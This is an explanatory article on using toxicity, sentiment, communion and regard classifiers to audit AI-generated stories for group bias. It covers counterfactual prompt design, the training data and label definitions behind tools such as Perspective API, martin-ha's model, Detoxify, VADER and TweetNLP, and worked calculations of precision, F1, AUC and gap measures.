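# Toxicity, Sentiment and Communion Classifiers as Instruments for Auditing Generated Stories

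## What is a classifier audit of generated stories?

A classifier audit of generated stories tests whether a language model writes differently about different groups of people. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The auditor has the model write many stories and varies only the group that the prompt mentions. A second program, called a classifier, assigns each story to a category, such as toxic or not toxic, and scores how strongly the story fits it. If stories about women and men get different average scores, the auditor has found a group gap. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-written animal stories, notes that audits of social bias often use short stories as test cases even when the researchers have no special interest in fiction.

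Auditors often use classifiers off the shelf, without retraining them or checking them on stories. Developers usually built these classifiers for other kinds of text, such as comments under news articles. So it is harder to know what a gap in scores implies about the stories than to find the gap.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model treats male and female characters alike. One prompt asks for a three-sentence story about Thomas, whose village has lost its bridge. The other prompt is the same except that Rebecca replaces Thomas. The model returns these two stories:

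> Thomas found the bridge gone and the village cut off. He drew up a plan, gave every neighbour a job and called the two latecomers idiots. By nightfall the first cart was across.

> Rebecca found the bridge gone and the village cut off. She made soup for the stranded families and sat up with a frightened child. By nightfall everyone was warm and singing.

The comparison works only if nothing else in the prompts differs. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) specify replacing every word that marks the group ("he", "husband", "Paul") with its counterpart and leaving all other words unchanged. Even then, "Thomas" and "Rebecca" may also suggest different ages, classes or religions, which is a reason to use lists of names, as Huang and colleagues did, rather than a single pair.

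An audit needs many stories per name, because the model picks its words partly at random and will write a different story next time. In an early audit, *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) wrote ten sentence openings such as "The woman worked as", swapped in six groups, and collected 500 continuations for each group in each of two contexts, occupations and respect. Current designs are larger. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for a bedtime story for a son or a daughter, varied the family's country of origin (35 countries) and the narrator (12 narrators), ran each combination five times, and kept 62,873 stories. They counted words from dictionaries instead of running a classifier, but the design is the same. Auditors need the repeats because a difference found in one may not hold in the next. For one model,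 GPT-4.1, the son–daughter difference in words of assertiveness and ability changed sign from one repeat to the next, while the difference in words of warmth kept its direction in all five.

Generation settings must match too. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) reports that changing the output length or the temperature (which controls how random the word choice is) can lead to contradictory conclusions from the same prompts and measure.

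Next comes the scoring. Some auditors first hide the group from the classifier: Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, replaced people's names with "Person" so that the scorer could not react to the name itself. Suppose the two bridge stories then get these scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Quality | Thomas | Rebecca |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Sentiment (1 = most positive) | 0.45 | 0.95 |
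| Agency (0 = wholly communal) | 0.90 | 0.15 |

In these tools, toxicity means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Auditors measure it to check whether a model's stories about one group contain more insults. Sentiment is how positive or negative a text's wording is overall. Measuring it can show that a model gives one group gloomier plots, even if the stories contain no insults.

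Toxicity and sentiment classifiers would not flag Rebecca's story, because it is polite and cheerful. Auditors therefore also score communion and agency, which psychologists treat as the two basic dimensions of social judgement. Communion covers warmth, care and cooperation; agency covers assertiveness, ability and the pursuit of goals. If Thomas organises and Rebecca makes soup in story after story, the model is repeating a stereotype, even if each story is pleasant.

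Auditors score stories automatically because there are too many for people to read. Muthukumarana and colleagues had human reviewers judge 100 of their stories, fewer than one in 600. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) scored at least 80 gigabytes of web text in one part of *RealToxicityPrompts* and said they relied on an automated tool because of that scale. A person and a model write some audited stories together, so a gap in those stories' scores reflects both. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) scored stories that people wrote with predictive text, and the median participant who received suggestions typed or edited about 55% of the words.

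### The construct and the score

The auditor wanted Thomas's toxicity score of 0.30 to measure hostility toward him, but in the story Thomas calls other people idiots. The construct is the quality one wants to measure, and the score is only a stand-in for it.

The distinction comes from the social sciences. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of socioeconomic status, which nobody can observe directly. A researcher might use income in its place, and in doing so assumes that income tracks status well enough for the purpose. Their other example is height, where the construct is simple and the error is the interesting part. Each measurement is the true value plus an error:

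measured value = true value + error

Generating more stories reduces random noise, but if a classifier scores stories about one group too harshly, a larger sample only makes the wrong answer more precise. Errors in measuring with a ruler are more or less random, so the average of many measurements approaches the true value. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. That error depends on the group, so averaging over a million profiles would not remove it.

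Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this to generative AI and count classifiers among the measuring instruments. In their example, someone who wants to measure text that demeans social groups first defines what counts, for instance any passage that equates a group with an animal or a disease, and then chooses the people or the program to find such passages. Someone who uses an off-the-shelf classifier reverses this order, because its makers have already settled the definition. Wallach and colleagues add that an instrument valid in one setting may fail in another, so each new use needs a new check.

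Two of the audits above contain such checks. Sheng and colleagues separated sentiment from regard, which is how favourably a text presents a particular person or group, whatever its overall mood. Their example "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is negative in sentiment and positive in regard. When people labelled model-written sentences for both, the rank correlation between the labels (1 means identical ordering, 0 no relation) was 0.95 for sentences about respect but 0.70 for sentences about occupations. Muthukumarana and colleagues compared their word counts with human reviewers' judgements of 50 story pairs. The correlation was 0.67 for communion but 0.25 for agency, with a margin of error for agency that included zero. The reviewers agreed well with one another about which story had more agency, so they were evidently responding to something that the agency word list did not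 capture.

### How often a classifier is wrong

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a story as toxic. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 stories and finds hostility in 50 of them. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags 40 of those 50, a true positive rate of 80%. It also flags 38 of the 950 harmless stories, a false positive rate of 4%. Lowering the threshold would flag more of both the hostile and the harmless stories.

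A false positive rate of 4% sounds small. But harmless stories far outnumber hostile ones, and of the 78 flags in this example 38 are mistakes. The share of flags that are right, called precision, is only 51%. F1 combines precision with the true positive rate in one number, which is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + misses) = 80 / (80 + 38 + 10) = 0.625

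Classifier errors that occur at the same rates in both groups tend to shrink a real gap. If 5% of Rebecca's stories and 10% of Thomas's are truly hostile, this classifier flags 7.8% and 11.6%, so a 5-point gap is measured as 3.8 points.

AUC doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two hostile stories score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the hostile story scores higher in five of the six possible hostile-harmless pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

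Each of these figures describes only the texts it was measured on. Perspective API, the Google-built toxicity scorer that Gehman and colleagues used, was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites and had an AUC of 0.97. When Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgements, the correlation was 0.83 on 100 web documents and 0.65 on 100 texts by the language model GPT-2. The scores matched their judgements less closely on machine text than on human text, and the machine texts were not stories.

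### From scores to a group gap

The simplest summary is the difference in means:

gap = average score for Thomas − average score for Rebecca

Another measure is the difference in the share of stories above a threshold. It is easy to explain to an outsider, but the result depends on the threshold someone picks. Suppose four stories about Thomas have sentiment scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and four about Rebecca have 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. Both averages are 0.5, so the difference in means is zero. At a threshold of 0.5, half of each group's stories count as positive, so the difference in shares is also zero. At a threshold of 0.65, the shares are 50% for Thomas and 0% for Rebecca. The stories about Thomas are more extreme in both directions, which the first two calculations miss.

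Huang and colleagues avoided the choice of threshold by averaging over all of them. The result is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions of scores:

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |T(t) − R(t)| dt

Here T(t) and R(t) are the shares of Thomas's and Rebecca's stories that score above t. When the two groups have equal numbers of stories, the distance can also be found by sorting each group's scores from lowest to highest, pairing them in order and averaging the differences. For the eight stories above, this gives (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3)/4 = 0.2. In a real case, Huang and colleagues had GPT-2 write 1,000 continuations of a sentence about a friend who is a baker and 1,000 about a friend who is an accountant. The continuations about the baker were more positive, and the distance was 0.13. This means that at a randomly chosen threshold, the shares of continuations counted as positive would differ by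 13 percentage points on average.

The distance is never negative, so it doesn't show which group's stories scored worse. Two batches of stories from the same prompt will also usually be a small distance apart by chance, so an auditor should measure that chance distance first and compare the distance between groups with it.

### The worst of k stories

Two further measures look at the worst text in a batch. Both go back to Gehman and colleagues, who in 2020 tested five models of the time, among them GPT-2 and GPT-3. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, gave the first half to a model as a prompt and collected 25 continuations, which Perspective API then scored. If s₁, …, sₖ are the toxicity scores of the k continuations of one prompt, the measures are:

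expected maximum toxicity = average over prompts of max(s₁, …, sₖ)

toxicity probability = share of prompts for which max(s₁, …, sₖ) ≥ 0.5

Expected maximum toxicity measures how toxic the worst continuation of a prompt tends to be, and toxicity probability measures how often at least one continuation crosses the toxicity threshold. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 0.50, which means that half of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries.

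Both measures rise with k, even when the model does not change. Imagine a model whose stories score 0.7 one time in ten and 0.1 otherwise. Its average is 0.16 at any sample size. The chance of at least one toxic story among k is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, and the expected maximum is 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.9ᵏ:

| k | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
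| 100 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

An auditor who generated five stories about Thomas and 25 about Rebecca would find a 52-point gap in toxicity probability even if the model wrote about them in the same way. Gehman and colleagues found that maximum toxicity scores also rise with the number of generations in real models. With no prompt, all five models had an expected maximum above 0.5 within 100 generations, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual model, uses 25 outputs per prompt in one test and 800 in another, and notes that toxicity probabilities are much higher in the second test partly because it uses more outputs.

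The high toxicity rates measured in 2020 no longer hold for models since trained to act as assistants. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), on prompts in English, German, Spanish and French, the base version of Meta's Llama 2 7B had a toxicity probability of 0.48 and its chat version 0.007. At a rate like 0.007, even a large audit may contain only a handful of toxic texts to compare between groups. The 2020 measurements will also soon be impossible to repeat. Perspective API, which scored the texts, will end service after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and its later versions already score the same texts differently.

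## How does a public toxic-comment model score a text?

In their study of stories written with predictive text, Baumler and Daumé measured toxicity with a public model called martin-ha/toxic-comment-model. It is free to download from the user account martin-ha on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Its documentation page, or model card, links to training code in what appears to be a student project from 2021. The training comments and their labels came from Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective API, so this small model shares its definition of toxicity with better-known tools.

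### From text to score

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, according to the model's configuration file on Hugging Face. In "He called the two latecomers idiots", the common words become one token each, while a rarer word such as "latecomers" may become several ("late", "com", "ers"). The tokenizer also adds one marker at the start of the text and another at the end.

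The model's configuration allows up to 512 tokens, including the two markers. That is somewhat under 400 English words, so an auditor has to shorten a longer story or score it in pieces. The limit also depends on the software. Spark NLP's *English DistilBertForSequenceClassification Cased model (from martin-ha)* (2023), a version of the same model for another text-processing library, lists a maximum of 128 tokens.

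The tokens then go to the encoder, DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018 after training it to guess hidden words in Wikipedia articles and self-published books. Each token enters DistilBERT as a list of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second list that depends on the token's position in the text. Six successive layers then update these numbers. In each layer, 12 "attention heads" compute weighted averages over all the tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens. The word "idiots" therefore ends up with different numbers in "he called them idiots" and "they felt like idiots".

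After the sixth layer, the model keeps only the 768 numbers at the start marker, which by then carry information from the whole text. Two small final layers reduce them to two outputs, z₀ for "non-toxic" and z₁ for "toxic". A formula called softmax turns the outputs into two scores that add up to 1:

toxicity score = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

If the story about Thomas and the bridge produces z₀ = 1.20 and z₁ = 0.35, its toxicity score is 1.42 / (3.32 + 1.42) = 0.30. The score depends only on the difference between the two outputs. If z₁ is higher than z₀ by 2, the score is 0.88, and if it is higher by 4, the score is 0.98.

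By default, the sample code on the card returns only the winning label and that label's score. It would return "non-toxic, 0.70" for Thomas's story and "non-toxic, 0.98" for Rebecca's. An auditor who read these numbers as toxicity scores would wrongly conclude that Rebecca's story was more toxic. When the label is "non-toxic", the toxicity score is 1 minus the number returned.

### Three hours of training

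The maker started from the existing DistilBERT model and adjusted its parameters on labeled comments so that the right label got a higher score. The comments came from a 2019 competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. According to the model's card on Hugging Face, training used 10% of the competition's training file and took about three hours on a single P-100 graphics processor. Hugging Face's dataset description, *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, lists 1,804,874 comments in the whole file, so the model learned from at most about 180,000. The saved model's name, checkpoint-27075, would match three passes through 80% of those comments in batches of 16, though that is a guess from the arithmetic.

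Hugging Face's file list for *toxic-comment-model* shows no change to the weights since the maker uploaded them more than four years ago. An auditor can therefore repeat an old measurement exactly, which Perspective API's users could not do after it was retrained. The model is also used in security testing. The documentation of garak, NVIDIA's tool for finding weaknesses in language models, lists a detector that runs on a backup copy. The copy's Hugging Face page has the same model card and lists 67 million parameters, far fewer than the language models it helps to test.

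### Who decided which comments were toxic?

The comments come from Civil Comments, a platform that ran comment sections for news sites. When it shut down at the end of 2017, it released about two million of them to the public, and Jigsaw paid for people to rate them. notebook.community's *Conversations Toxicity Detection* reproduces Kaggle's account of the procedure. Up to ten crowd workers (sometimes many more) read each comment and followed the instruction "Rate the toxicity of this comment". They had four options:

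- Very toxic: a very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful comment, with a high chance of driving you out of a discussion or stopping you from sharing your view.
- Toxic: a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is somewhat likely to do so.
- Hard to say.
- Not toxic.

Jigsaw then calculated the fraction of ratings that fell under the first two options, and the competition counted a comment as toxic if the fraction was at least 0.5. Suppose one rater chooses "very toxic", four choose "toxic", two "hard to say" and three "not toxic". The fraction is 5/10, so the comment counts as toxic. If one of the first five had chosen "hard to say" instead, the fraction would be 4/10 and the comment would not count as toxic. The sample comment in the dataset description had only four raters, so one rater could change the fraction by 0.25.

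Since martin-ha's model has only two labels, its maker must have applied a cut-off too, presumably the same one. The cut-off removes the distinction between a comment that half the raters found toxic and one that all of them found very toxic. A high score therefore indicates confidence that a text is toxic, and a text that scores 0.9 isn't necessarily more severely toxic than one that scores 0.6. At best, the score estimates the probability that at least half of a group of raters would have called the text toxic.

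Ratings also depend on who the raters are. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) asked 17,280 people to judge comments and found some form of disagreement on 85% of them. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw later compared ratings from separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who belonged to neither group. Jigsaw reports on Perspective API's *Research* page that a rater's identity made a statistically significant difference to ratings of comments about identity, but a yes/no label records neither the rater's identity nor any disagreement between raters.

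### "And" or "or"

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone away. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found that Jigsaw's annotation scheme treats these two conditions as alternatives, so raters could call a comment toxic if it met either one. The instructions that Rieder and Skop (2021) quote in *The fabrics of machine moderation* also present them as alternatives, describing a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

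It is less clear that the finding applies to the comments used to train martin-ha's model. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) presented this dataset in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* and reported that its raters followed the guidelines published for Perspective API. That suggests the raters saw the wording Rieder and Skop quote, which has "or otherwise". But Kaggle's account of the same data has "that is" in its place, so the labels may reflect either wording.

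The choice between "or" and "and" matters considerably for stories. Thomas calls two latecomers idiots, which is rude, but the story contains no discussion for anyone to leave. With "or", the rudeness alone makes the text toxic, while with "and" a rater would also have to imagine a reader who stops reading because of it. The "or" version also counts polite but upsetting texts as toxic, such as a quiet description of a child's death, if a rater thinks they would put people off.

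The link between toxicity and leaving is in doubt. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent on the feeds. At least some toxic content evidently keeps people reading, so whether a text drives readers away depends partly on the readers.

Crowd workers rated Perspective's training comments without seeing the surrounding conversation, according to Rieder and Skop. Jigsaw's research page lists a study in which context made some comments seem more toxic and others less, and a significant share of judgements were reversed when raters didn't see it. In a story, the plot provides this context by establishing whether "idiots" is a bully's taunt or a joke between friends. Because the model was trained on labels for comments read in isolation, it had little opportunity to learn how a plot changes the meaning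 of an insult.

### What 94% accuracy means

The card reports 94% accuracy and an F1 of 0.59 on 10,000 comments that the maker had held out of training. These two numbers are enough to work out how many toxic comments the model caught. Accuracy of 94% means 600 errors, counting false flags and misses together. With C for the number of correct flags, the formula for F1 becomes

0.59 = 2C / (2C + 600)

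which gives C ≈ 430. The model raised about 430 correct alarms and made about 600 errors.

To split the errors into false flags and misses, one needs the share of toxic comments. The card does not give it for the 10,000 test comments, but Borkan and colleagues put it at 8.00% for the whole dataset. If the test comments were a fair sample, about 800 were toxic:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
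|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 430 | 370 | 800 |
| Not toxic | 230 | 8,970 | 9,200 |
| Total | 660 | 9,340 | 10,000 |

Precision is 430/660, or 65%, so about one flag in three was wrong. The true positive rate, also called recall, is 430/800, or 54%, so the model missed nearly half of the toxic comments. It wrongly flagged 230 of the 9,200 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 2.5%. Because the card rounds its figures, precision could be between about 59% and 74%, and recall between about 48% and 60%.

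A model that never flags anything would be right on 9,200 of the same 10,000 comments, which is 92% accuracy, but it would detect no toxic comments and its F1 would be 0. The accuracy of martin-ha's model is only two percentage points higher. F1 is a fairer measure because it leaves out the thousands of harmless comments that any model gets right by not flagging them.

An auditor of stories may get lower precision, even if the model has the same error rates on stories as on comments. Suppose that only 1% of 10,000 stories are toxic. The model would correctly flag about 54 of the 100 toxic stories and wrongly flag about 248 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so precision would fall to 18%. Toxic stories may well be this rare in an audit of models trained as assistants.

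All these figures are averages over comments on every subject. According to the model card, the model does worse on comments that mention certain groups, especially Muslims and Jews. This could create a false gap between groups in an audit.

### Detoxify

Auditors who want more detail than one toxicity score can use Detoxify, a set of three free models by Laura Hanu and colleagues at the company Unitary. The original model, toxic-bert, uses the full-size BERT and was trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. TensorFlow's *wikipedia_toxicity_subtypes* describes the labels on these comments as majority votes. The second model, "unbiased", was trained on the same Civil Comments data as martin-ha's model, and the third covers seven languages.

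Toxic-bert gives a text six scores: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. A text can be an insult and obscene at once, so the scores should not have to add up to 1. Models of this kind therefore apply a separate formula, the sigmoid, to each output:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sample code for Hugging Face's *toxic-comment-moderator*, a similar model with the same six labels, scores each label separately and gives each its own threshold. Separate scores could help distinguish a villain's threat from a narrator's sneer at an ethnic group, which a single toxicity score might rate equally.

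Detoxify's model card, Hanu's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, warns that a comment with swear words or insults is likely to score as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", including when the author is joking or mocking themselves. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, Detoxify's makers give the example "I am tired of writing this stupid essay", which scores 99.7% although it is not hostile to anyone. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* adds that the warning holds "even in the unbiased model". The martin-ha model learned from the same comments as the unbiased model, so it may well have the same fault, although its card does not mention it.

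Detoxify's reported scores cannot be compared with martin-ha's F1 of 0.59, although they are much higher, because they are based on AUC. Hanu reports that toxic-bert has an average AUC of 0.986 over its labels, and that the unbiased model scores 0.936 on a measure combining AUC over all comments with AUC for comments about particular groups. AUC measures only ranking, so it can be close to 1 even when harmless texts are so common that many flags are wrong. Hanu also warns that the copies on Hugging Face give different results from the Detoxify library, so an auditor should record which one produced the scores.

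### Perspective API

Perspective API differs from both in that users never had the model itself. They sent a text to Google's server and got back scores for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. According to a passage from its documentation that a user quotes on GitHub, a toxicity score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Rieder and Skop point out that a higher score does not mean a more severe insult, which is also true of martin-ha's model.

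Hartmann and colleagues dispute even the simple reading. They report that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, which no real collection of comments resembles. The effect of that choice can be large. Suppose, generously, that the scores are accurate probabilities for such an even mix, and that a score distinguishes toxic from harmless texts equally well elsewhere. For a collection with a different share of toxic texts, one would have to convert the odds:

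real odds = score / (1 − score) × share toxic / share non-toxic

If 8% of comments are toxic, as in the Civil Comments data, a Perspective score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 × 0.08/0.92 = 0.35, or a 26% probability that the comment is toxic. Martin-ha's model was trained on a sample of that data, apparently without balancing the two classes. If its scores were accurate probabilities, a score of 0.5 would correspond to about 0.92 on Perspective's scale. A threshold of 0.5 would then be much stricter in martin-ha's model than in Perspective API, so an auditor could not directly compare the shares of stories that the two tools label toxic.

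Scores from either tool may be poor probabilities, so the conversion illustrates the problem but does not solve it. Performance can also drop sharply on a new task. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets from the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 against human judgements of political incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. This may partly be because incivility differs somewhat from toxicity, but an auditor who uses a toxicity score to look for hostility toward a character also applies it to a somewhat different construct.

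## How is sentiment scored?

VADER and TweetNLP's sentiment model are two popular tools for scoring sentiment. VADER adds up ratings of single words according to fixed rules, so anyone can recalculate a score by hand. The TweetNLP model, which Baumler and Daumé used on their stories, is a neural network that learned from labelled tweets, as martin-ha's model learned from labelled comments.

### VADER: ratings and rules

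Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built *VADER* to score social media posts. They collected over 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations that might express a feeling. Ten people rated each one, without any context, from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). Hutto and Gilbert kept just over 7,500 items that had a non-zero average rating and on which the raters roughly agreed. "Okay" has a rating of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Words not on the list count as zero.

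Five rules then adjust the ratings. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the exact numbers for the version in NLTK, a Python library for analysing text:

- A negation such as "not" or "never" among the three words before a rated word multiplies its rating by −0.74.
- An intensifier such as "very" directly before the word moves the rating 0.293 further from zero, and a softener such as "slightly" moves it 0.293 closer. The effect is a little smaller from two or three words away.
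- Capital letters move the rating 0.733 further from zero, unless the whole text is in capitals.
- The word "but" halves all ratings before it and multiplies all ratings after it by 1.5.
- Each exclamation mark, up to four, moves the total 0.292 further from zero.

Hutto and Gilbert measured the effects of capitals, intensifiers and exclamation marks by having 30 people rate tweets that differed only in these features. The last step squeezes the adjusted total, s, into the range from −1 to 1:

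compound score = s / √(s² + 15)

Take the sentence "The night was horrible, but Rebecca's soup was very good!" It contains two rated words:

| Step | "horrible" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from the list | −2.5 | 1.9 |
| After "very" | −2.5 | 2.193 |
| After "but" | −1.25 | 3.290 |

The total is 2.040, and the exclamation mark raises it to 2.332. The compound score is 2.332 / √(5.44 + 15) = 0.52, which is moderately positive. Replacing "very good" with "not good" would change the score to −0.69. The same arithmetic reproduces the outputs in VADER's *Python Code Example*, such as 0.4404 for "The book was good."

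### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

VADER counts a negation only when it comes shortly before the sentiment word. In "She did not think the soup was good", "not" is five words before "good", so VADER ignores it and gives the sentence 0.44, the same score as for the good book.

The NLTK code also mishandles repeated words. When a word occurs twice in exactly the same form, the code checks the words around the first occurrence both times. In "The soup was not good on Monday. It was good on Tuesday", it therefore negates both uses of "good" and gives a score of −0.59, when the rules applied correctly would give 0.13. This may rarely matter in tweets, which are short, but stories often repeat words. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) used the NLTK tool to measure the positivity of texts, including stories, that language models had rewritten up to 50 times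 in a chain.

The squeezing formula also hides differences between long texts, so a story with twice as many happy words as another can have practically the same score. One "good" gives a score of 0.44 and two give 0.70, but ten give 0.98 and twenty give 0.99. One way around this, described in VADER's documentation, is to split articles or novels into sentences and score each sentence separately. Splitting also limits the distortion from repeated words and from "but", which otherwise changes the weight of every rated word in the story.

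To count stories as positive or negative, an auditor must also choose cut-offs. Hutto and Gilbert counted scores above 0.05 as positive and below −0.05 as negative. This neutral band is so narrow that a single word rated 0.2 is enough to put a text outside it. VADER's *About the Scoring* gives 0.5 and −0.5 as typical values, and Dhamala and colleagues used these in their audit. With these wider cut-offs, "The book was good" counts as neutral instead of positive.

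Hutto and Gilbert tested VADER on about 4,200 tweets, where its scores correlated at 0.88 with the average rating of 20 people, about the same as a single human rater's (0.89). They also tested it on film reviews, product reviews and newspaper opinion pieces, but not on fiction. On sentences written by language models, Sheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.74 between VADER's scores and people's sentiment labels. That figure may be too high, because they had used VADER to pick equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, and clear cases are easier to rank.

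VADER's advantage is that an auditor can find such faults by reading the code, and can fix some of them. If the word list lacks a word that matters in stories, the auditor can add it by having ten people rate the word and entering their average rating in the file, as VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions* explains.

### TweetNLP: three probabilities

*TweetNLP* (Camacho-Collados, Rezaee et al., 2022) presents a set of models for analysing social media. Its sentiment model had been downloaded more than 15 million times by January 2022, more than any other model on Hugging Face. The model is a transformer, like DistilBERT, and is based on RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Its developers first trained RoBERTa further on tens of millions of unlabelled tweets so that it would learn slang, hashtags and emoji. They then trained it on tweets that people had labelled as negative, neutral or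 positive for the 2017 SemEval research competition.

The model has three outputs, one for each label, and softmax turns them into the probabilities P(negative), P(neutral) and P(positive). To compare averages between groups, an auditor usually wants one number per story. A simple choice is to count negative as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as 1, and to take the average weighted by the probabilities:

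sentiment = P(positive) − P(negative)

Suppose the model gives Thomas's bridge story probabilities of 0.30 for negative, 0.50 for neutral and 0.20 for positive. The sentiment is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts this to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Merging the three probabilities into one score loses information. A story with probabilities of 0.05 negative, 0.90 neutral and 0.05 positive has a sentiment of 0, and so does one with 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The model gives the first story a high probability of being neutral, but rates the second as equally likely to be positive or negative, perhaps because both moods are strong. An auditor who used P(positive) alone would score the stories 0.05 and 0.45, and could find a gap that doesn't appear in the merged score. *Tweet Insights* (2023), which tracks how sentiment about particular terms changes from month to month, avoids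 choosing a formula by averaging each of the model's scores separately over many tweets. An audit could do the same for each group of characters.

Probabilities also mean something different from VADER's scores. VADER scores "great" higher than "good" because its raters found the word stronger. A high P(positive), like a high toxicity score from martin-ha's model, indicates confidence in the label rather than strength.

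On the SemEval test tweets, the model's macro-averaged recall is 73.7%. This is the mean of its recall for each of the three labels, so each label counts equally, however common it is. For example, a model that found 80% of the negative tweets, 66% of the neutral ones and 75% of the positive ones would score 73.7%. Random guessing would score 33%. An older method based on word frequencies scored 62.9% on the same test, and RoBERTa without the extra training on unlabelled tweets scored 71.3%.

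Familiarity with Twitter therefore added only 2.4 points, which is mildly encouraging for using the model on other text. But all these systems learned sentiment from labelled tweets, and most tweets consist of a single sentence, according to *TweetEval* (2020). The bridge stories contain both a disaster and a rescue, which rarely fit in one sentence. The benchmark's tweets are also old, dating from 2018 at the latest according to *TimeLMs* (2022).

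### The mood of a text and its attitude to a person

Even a perfectly accurate sentiment score may not measure what an auditor wants to know, such as how favorably a story portrays a character. "She nursed her dying brother with great tenderness" describes a sad event but shows the woman in a good light, while "He was delighted to have cheated her" describes a happy man but makes him look bad.

Sentiment closely follows wording. In the instructions Sheng and colleagues gave their annotators, "Finland won against Russia" counts as positive language and "Russia lost to Finland" as negative, although both report the same result.

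Suppose a model often writes about women who care for dying relatives and men who get away with fraud. The stories about women could have lower average sentiment even though they portray their characters far more favourably. An auditor who treated sentiment as a measure of attitude towards the characters would wrongly conclude that the model was biased against women.

VADER can also reach a sensible score by accident. In the sentence about the dying brother, "great" only means "much", but VADER adds 3.1 for it, as it would in "with great cruelty". Some damaging statements contain no emotional words. Sheng and colleagues ran two popular sentiment tools on "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years", and both scored it as neutral.

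### Regard

Sheng and colleagues proposed a measure called regard, which scores the attitude toward a person or group directly. They asked annotators how a sentence would affect most people's regard for XYZ, a placeholder for the person or group. Only information about XYZ's own character or conduct counts. Being murdered by a neighbour doesn't affect regard, and being laid off usually doesn't, but being fired lowers it because it suggests that XYZ did something wrong. By this standard, "He was delighted to have cheated her" lowers regard for him and presumably leaves regard for her unchanged.

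Occupation also affects regard. In the guidelines, working as a doctor is positive, working as a waitress has no effect and working as an escort is negative. A model that makes its men doctors and its women waitresses would therefore produce a gap in regard even if it wrote nothing unkind about anyone. This helps reveal stereotypes, but it also means the labels reflect common judgements about which jobs deserve respect.

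The training data came from the audit's ten sentence openings, each completed for women, men, Black people, White people, gay people and straight people. Sheng and colleagues cut each continuation to at most one sentence. For every combination of opening and group, they picked three sentences that VADER rated positive and three it rated negative, for a total of 360. They replaced the group's name with "XYZ" so that it wouldn't sway the annotators, and three people labelled each sentence. They then dropped sentences that most annotators found mixed or meaningless, and those with no majority label, which left 302.

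People agreed slightly more when labeling regard than when labeling sentiment. Counting only the positive, neutral and negative labels, Fleiss' kappa was 0.67 for regard and 0.60 for sentiment, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Regard is evidently clear enough for people to apply. However, VADER's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.61 with the regard labels, and 0.54 for sentences about occupations.

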